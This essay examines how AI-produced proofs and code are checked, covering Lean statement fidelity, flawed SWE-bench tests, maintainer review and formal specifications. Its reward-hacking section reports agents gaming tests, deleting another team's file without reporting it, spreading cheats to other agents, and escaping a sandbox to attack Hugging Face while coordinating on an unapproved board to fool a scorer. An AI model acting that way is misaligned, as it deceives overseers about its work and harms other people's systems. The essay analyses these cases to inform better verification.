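Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman thinks that mathematicians come to know things by doubting them. One example, borrowed from Bessis, is the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries and fails to picture a third point ends up convinced, with some idea of why the claim is true. Lean replaces this doubting with a mechanical check, so its users can be convinced of a theorem without learning why it is true.

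Most of us accept the Riemann hypothesis on authority. We haven't compiled the code, and we believe the people who say they have. But this is much safer than believing an eminent mathematician who says that a long proof looks right, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, and a false report would be unlikely to last a week.

We still take experts' word for it when we accept that the formal statement is the right one. Few people can judge whether mathlib's `riemannZeta` is the zeta function, and the rest of us rely on specialists who say they have vetted it. Their word deserves a lot of trust because the definition is short and public, and a mistake in it would tend to show up in the work other people have built on it. The 218 definitions in OpenAI's August files don't have this history of use by others.

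### How far the work can shrink

People have to read only the goal and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic reports that people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal, while Claude's agents wrote the thousands of intermediate statements and checked one another's. If an agent mistranslated one of them, the final proof is still valid, because Lean's kernel accepts the theorem only if it follows from what the agents actually proved. But if a project offers a whole textbook or paper as checked mathematics, every statement has to be faithful to the source.

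Shared definitions reduce the work further, because experts vet a definition once and later users don't have to. Kallel and El Louadi recommend that AI systems use library definitions wherever they exist, even if this makes the files longer. This would help least in newer or more specialised fields, where the library may not have the definitions yet and somebody has to write and vet them first.

Proponents of the argument from experts don't think AI can check that a formal statement matches an informal question. They argue that a mechanical check would need a formal version of the question, which somebody would then have to check too, so at some point a person has to judge whether a piece of code means what people intended. This shows that a proof checker can't do the whole job, but not that the judge has to be a person. A language model that compares an English sentence with a Lean statement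 makes the same kind of informal judgement as a mathematician, so whether it can do the job depends on how often it is right.

The results so far are mixed. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AIs doing most of the checking for fidelity. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who went through one of the books. Meta's paper said that 56% of that book's target statements had been formalised, but the user couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), an author reviewed seven formalisations that had passed the automatic tests and found four faithful. Of the other three, one had a gap in its central definition, one covered only one direction of an "if and only if" statement, and one made its main concepts trivial.

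*Paper2Lean* (2026) reports much better results. Its system translated 20 research papers into Lean, and four optimisation experts judged 473 of the 494 translated items (95.7%) faithful. Lean had accepted all 21 unfaithful items, about one per paper. With so few errors the system is useful, but its translations still need checking. The papers all came from one field, so the rate may not hold elsewhere.

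AI auditors can at least show experts where to look. Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT which parts of the Navier–Stokes paper worried them, and it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. A stricter auditor will also raise false alarms. The one in *Fyan* (2026) rejected a statement that experts accepted, because it omitted the assumption, made throughout the textbook, that a space was finite-dimensional. A specialist can dismiss an objection like that in seconds, so a fairly high rate of false alarms would be acceptable if the auditor missed fewer real errors. Other tools, surveyed in *ProofVMM* (2026), translate the Lean statement back into English to make differences from the original easier to see.

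Another approach is to have two people or systems formalise the same question separately, and then ask for a Lean proof that each version implies the other. But once somebody has proved both statements, each trivially implies the other, because one can prove the conclusion and ignore the premise. In this sense, "2 + 2 = 4" implies Fermat's Last Theorem. *SemantEq* (2026) therefore checks that the proof uses one statement to derive the other. If the two versions pass, any remaining mistake is probably one that both translators made.

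A specialist may need only minutes to check that a formal statement matches the intended theorem if it uses a library definition, but days if it uses twenty new ones. The few people who can do this have other work and aren't paid for the checking. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that journals require a named expert to certify the formal statement, and that they give that person credit. An important theorem is worth a few days of a specialist's time.

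Shared definitions and AI auditors do little to help judge a theorem's significance. Somebody still has to decide which of several hundred new theorems deserve attention and explain those. AI may come to help with the explaining, but an explanation works only if a person reads it. Nobody has yet written such an explanation for the Riemann hypothesis.

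## What software shows: tests, reviewers and proofs about programs

Programmers seldom have a formal specification that a machine can check their code against. Most rely on tests and on colleagues who read their code, and AI has greatly increased the amount of code to test and review. AI companies also use tests to rank their models, so researchers have studied unusually closely how often tests accept incorrect code or reject correct code.

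### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of AI programming, uses only tests to grade a model's code. Each problem comes from a real fault report about one of 12 open-source Python projects, whose programmers later fixed the fault. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others already pass and should keep passing, which catches repairs that break something else. The model solves the problem only if its code passes every test.

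In 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to remove unfair problems. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as a set called SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then routinely quoted results on this set when they released a leading model.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems.

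In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One problem concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs and was ignoring the types that programmers had declared. The project's own fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the problem description doesn't mention it. A model that fixes the fault correctly but gives its function another name gets an error before any tests run.

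In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, an update to the maths library SymPy repaired three faults in a function for modular arithmetic. The benchmark's description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed.

OpenAI picked problems its model had struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't describe the whole benchmark. It still comes to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

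A model could still pass the tests if it had memorized the answers. The problems come from public projects, and every model that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some problems or fixes word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A pass on a problem like this is evidence of memorization and only weak evidence of programming ability.

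OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the share of its 731 public tasks that models solved rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken.

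The agents and the engineers differed most over tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. For someone who uses AI at work, this flaw is more dangerous than a test that rejects good code. A programmer whose good code is rejected loses some time finding out why, but when bad code passes, nobody may have a reason to look.

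### Tests that accept wrong code

Suppose someone asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and tests only whether it turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. A function that always returns [1, 2, 3] will pass. A human programmer would submit this only as a joke or to deceive. But developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, and some models have learned to pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

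In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests that shows how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Gray Swan counts a model as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

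The second column of the table gives the cheating rates of five models. The other two columns are illustrative and rest on invented assumptions that every model gets 60% of its honest attempts right, and that the tests accept all correct honest attempts and all cheats but reject all honest failures.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Results the tests would accept | Share of accepted results that are cheats |
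|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 60% | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 62% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 63% | 13% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 85% | 74% |

On these assumptions, anyone who looked only at accepted results would think Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best of the five at programming, although about three-quarters of its accepted work would be fake. This overstates the problem, because real tests would catch some cheating and Gray Swan's count includes some misbehaviour unrelated to tests. But a company that chooses a model by how much of its work passes could easily make this mistake.

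Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so we can't rank the leading models very precisely. But the gap between 4% and 50% is far too large to be noise. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for its own public tests but sells private ones to AI developers.

Cheating can also spread when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of those that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

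Vaid found that 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems where there was nothing to copy, at a rate of 70% among agents that had once seen a cheat succeed, against 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty. Anyone running a team of agents should therefore probably delete a rejected cheat from the shared record, since labelling it "rejected" leaves the idea there for other agents to use.

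A more serious case occurred in July 2026. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

Hidden tests make cheating harder because an agent can't write code to fit examples it has never seen. They don't help much when nobody has described the job properly, so projects rely on people in those cases.

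### What maintainers turn down

A change can pass every test and still be unwelcome. It may duplicate code the project already has, or ignore the project's conventions in a way that makes the next repair harder. The maintainers responsible for an open-source project decide whether to merge the change.

In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes addressing 95 problems. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers judged each change as they would in ordinary work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

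Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so they also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before. They accepted 68% of these. The researchers therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model whose changes were approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

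The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, some broke code elsewhere in the project, and some didn't fix the fault, even though the tests had passed. An experienced user of AI could ask for tidier code and probably get it, but would have to notice that a change hadn't fixed the fault before asking for another.

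The comparison disadvantages the models because each had a single attempt, whereas human contributors get comments and try again. But it also favors them, because the maintainers disregarded missing tests, which they would normally expect from a contributor. The fixes were also small, and the human versions changed about 17 lines on average. The models are now more than a year old, so the figure of one half is probably out of date. But if passing the tests overstated the models' usefulness this much in 2025, METR's finding that experienced programmers were slower with AI that year is a little less surprising.

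The maintainers also looked at 31 changes, across 27 problems, that had failed the tests. They found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because a test that would reject some correct code may never have been run on any. On the hardest problems, many of the failed attempts were presumably wrong anyway. Twenty-seven problems are also too few to establish how often tests reject valid fixes.

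### Writing a maintainer's judgement down

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) call correctness "table stakes" and ask whether a maintainer would merge the code. More than 20 maintainers based tasks on their own projects, wrote the grading criteria, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

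Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, scores a solution zero if it fails any of the criteria marked as blocking. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total of the criteria the solution meets. Compared with version 1.1, the new version draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria, and its model solutions change 89% more lines of code.

Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. Suppose a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a closely related part. A good programmer would look for the second bug and fix it, even though the user hasn't asked. A model that fixed only the reported bug would still pass a test based solely on the user's report.

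Cognition contrasts this with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the model has to write a faster version of graph-matching software. The instructions name the exact release the new version must agree with, list the features it may leave out, and set a target of 5,000 times the original speed. Cognition says models have become very good at tasks like that but still struggle to work out a user's unstated intentions.

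The scores support this. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon trailed the leader by 17 and 19 points, though they had been only about seven points behind on the previous version, with 47.6% and 47.5%. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the best result in a comparison published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

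A solution that meets the blocking criteria but misses some of the others gets partial marks, so a score of 49.1% reflects both how often the model succeeds and how well it does. It is not the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge. The standard is also demanding for people. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's own solution differs from the change the project merged, because further review kept finding subtle faults. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in the code the project was using.

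So a computer can apply some of a maintainer's judgement, but only after the maintainer spends a working week writing it down. That is worth doing for a benchmark that will grade dozens of models, but not for a single change to a program, which a maintainer could just read.

### When the changes pile up

Reading a change takes less work than writing it, but a team has to read every change. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 20 changes a week, and AI raises the number submitted from 20 to 40. After five weeks, 100 changes will be waiting unless the reviewers spend half as long on each.

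Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found a similar pattern in 2025 in records from more than 10,000 developers. Developers on teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more changes, but review times were 91% longer. AI use was also associated with 9% more bugs per developer. Taken at face value, these figures imply about 10% fewer bugs per completed task (1.09 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 0.90), so whether the result looks good or bad depends on whether bugs are counted per developer or per task. The data can't show that AI caused any of these differences, because teams that adopt it early may differ in other ways.

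A 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by DORA, a research programme at Google, found a similar pattern. Greater use of AI was associated with faster but less stable software delivery, meaning that more releases failed or needed urgent repair.

Atlassian, which sells software to development teams, asks developers how much time AI saves them. The share who reported saving ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in its 2026 survey. This is hard to reconcile with METR's survey, whose respondents thought their gains had grown over roughly the same period. Models certainly improved during that year, but perhaps developers had begun to subtract the hours they spent on review, or had forgotten how long the work used to take. A different mix of respondents could also explain the fall.

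The DORA and Atlassian figures are self-reported, and METR's first trial showed how wrong programmers can be about their own speed. Measuring how long a company's changes wait for review would be a better way to tell whether review has become the bottleneck there.

### What a proof about a program guarantees

A proof can cover every possible input, which no number of tests can do. For example, a function that sorts numbers could be given 10²⁰ different lists of ten whole numbers from 0 to 99. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 3,000 years, and lists of other lengths would still be untested.

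Before anyone can prove that the function works, somebody has to state what "works" means. The obvious specification is that the output is in order. Here is a program that meets it, with a proof in Lean:

```
def lazySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem lazySort_in_order (l : List Nat) :
    (lazySort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a function that ignores its input and returns the empty list. The theorem states that, for every list `l`, each number in the output is less than or equal to every number after it. This is true because the empty list has no numbers to be out of order, so Lean accepts the proof even though the program is useless.

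The specification also has to require that the function keeps the numbers it started with:

```
def SortsCorrectly (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, (f l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f l).Perm l
```

The symbol `∀` means "for every" and `∧` means "and". `Perm` requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with each number appearing as often as it does in the input. If the specification required only that the same *values* appear, a function could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3], which in a list of payments would mean losing a payment.

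One simple method that meets the full specification is to take the numbers one at a time and put each into its proper place in a list that is already in order. The proof follows the same steps:

1. The empty list is in order.
2. Putting a number directly before the first larger one, or at the end if there is none, keeps an ordered list in order.
3. This adds the new number and leaves all the others in the list.
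4. Therefore, however many numbers there are, the final list is in order and contains exactly the original numbers.

A function that always returns [1, 2, 3] can't pass, and neither can any other trick that depends on knowing which examples the tests use. An agent could still cheat by changing the specification. If it writes both the program and the specification, it can require only that the output be in order, then return an empty list. As with theorem statements, the remedy is for a person to write or read the specification and prevent the agent from changing it.

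Even the full specification leaves out speed and the handling of ties. The method above can need about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million numbers, while a better one needs about 20 million. As for ties, a shop that sorts its orders by customer name may want each customer's orders to stay in date order, but if the specification covers only the names, a program can shuffle those orders and still be provably correct. A programmer who has had this problem before will know to ask about it.

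### AI and the cost of proof

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI will bring formal proof into mainstream programming. His argument is mainly about how much work proofs take. His example is seL4, an operating system core with 8,700 lines of code, which researchers verified in 2009. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code. At that rate, verifying a business program of 100,000 lines would take about 230 person-years.

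Few companies would pay for that, and Kleppmann thinks most were right not to, because the bugs cost them less than the proofs would have. He expects proofs to become cheaper than bugs once AI writes them. He also thinks AI makes proofs more necessary, since people can't carefully review everything that models write. He would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than check the code himself, and he would prefer AI code with such a proof to code written by hand.

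The amount of proof to be written no longer looks like an obstacle. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, the 100,000-line program would need 2.3 million lines of proof, and Claude's agents wrote 13.4 million lines of Lean in 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem. But the theorem had a one-line goal and a published proof to follow, whereas someone would have to work out what the business program is supposed to do.

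De Moura's argument in his 2026 essay on who will verify AI-written software rests on the same change in the effort required. In his example, Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. The new version passed the library's existing tests. Claude also proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level.

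That guarantee is valuable because a compression library that silently corrupts files can do serious damage. But the theorem has the same sort of gap as "the output is in order". A compressor that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it, and so would one that used a private format no other program could read. The existing tests cover some of this gap by checking the library's behaviour on real examples. The tests and the proof check different things, so a careful engineer would want both.

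De Moura would start with the software that other programs depend on, such as encryption, compression, data storage and compilers. This makes sense because one proof about a shared library protects every program that uses it. These libraries also tend to have short, stable specifications, because people have already agreed what encryption or compression should do.

### Software without a specification

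The usual objection is that most business software isn't like this. Nobody has written down exactly what a company's expenses system should do, for example. Some of the rules are in a policy document, while others are known only to a few people in accounts and change when one of them retires. A rule that the company pays "reasonable" travel costs has no formal meaning. Before anyone could prove such a program correct, the company would have to settle hundreds of questions it has so far left open.

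FrontierCode gives some support to the objection. Models do well when the instructions are precise and much less well when they have to infer them, and a proof requires the most precise instructions. It's also hard to see how anyone would formalise a maintainer's complaint that a change doesn't fit the project's design.

One reply is that a specification needn't cover everything. Nobody can prove that the expenses system pays only reasonable costs, but someone could prove that it never pays the same claim twice, or that nobody can approve their own claim. These are short statements, and a manager who can't program could confirm that they are what the company wants. Proving them would be worthwhile even if the rest of the system relied on ordinary tests.

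De Moura also replies that a simple program can serve as the specification for a complicated one. An engineer writes a slow version that is obviously right, and the AI writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same answer. The slow sorting method above could serve as the specification for a faster one. A company replacing an old payroll system could use the old system as the specification, but a new system proved to behave identically would have the same bugs.

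AI can also help to write specifications. A model could draft twenty precise rules from the expenses policy, and the people in accounts could check which are true. They would probably find this easier than writing the rules themselves, and some of the rules would expose disagreements that the company ought to settle anyway. But busy people tend to agree to a list that looks sensible, and a missing rule is harder to notice than a wrong one.

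The replies work best for faults that recur in many programs. The app owners in Iaso's example, whose users could see "other people's stuff", needed a rule that no user can open another user's private records without permission. Almost every app with user accounts needs this rule, so an experienced engineer could write it once and a development tool could include it by default. The owners would then only have to decide which records are private.
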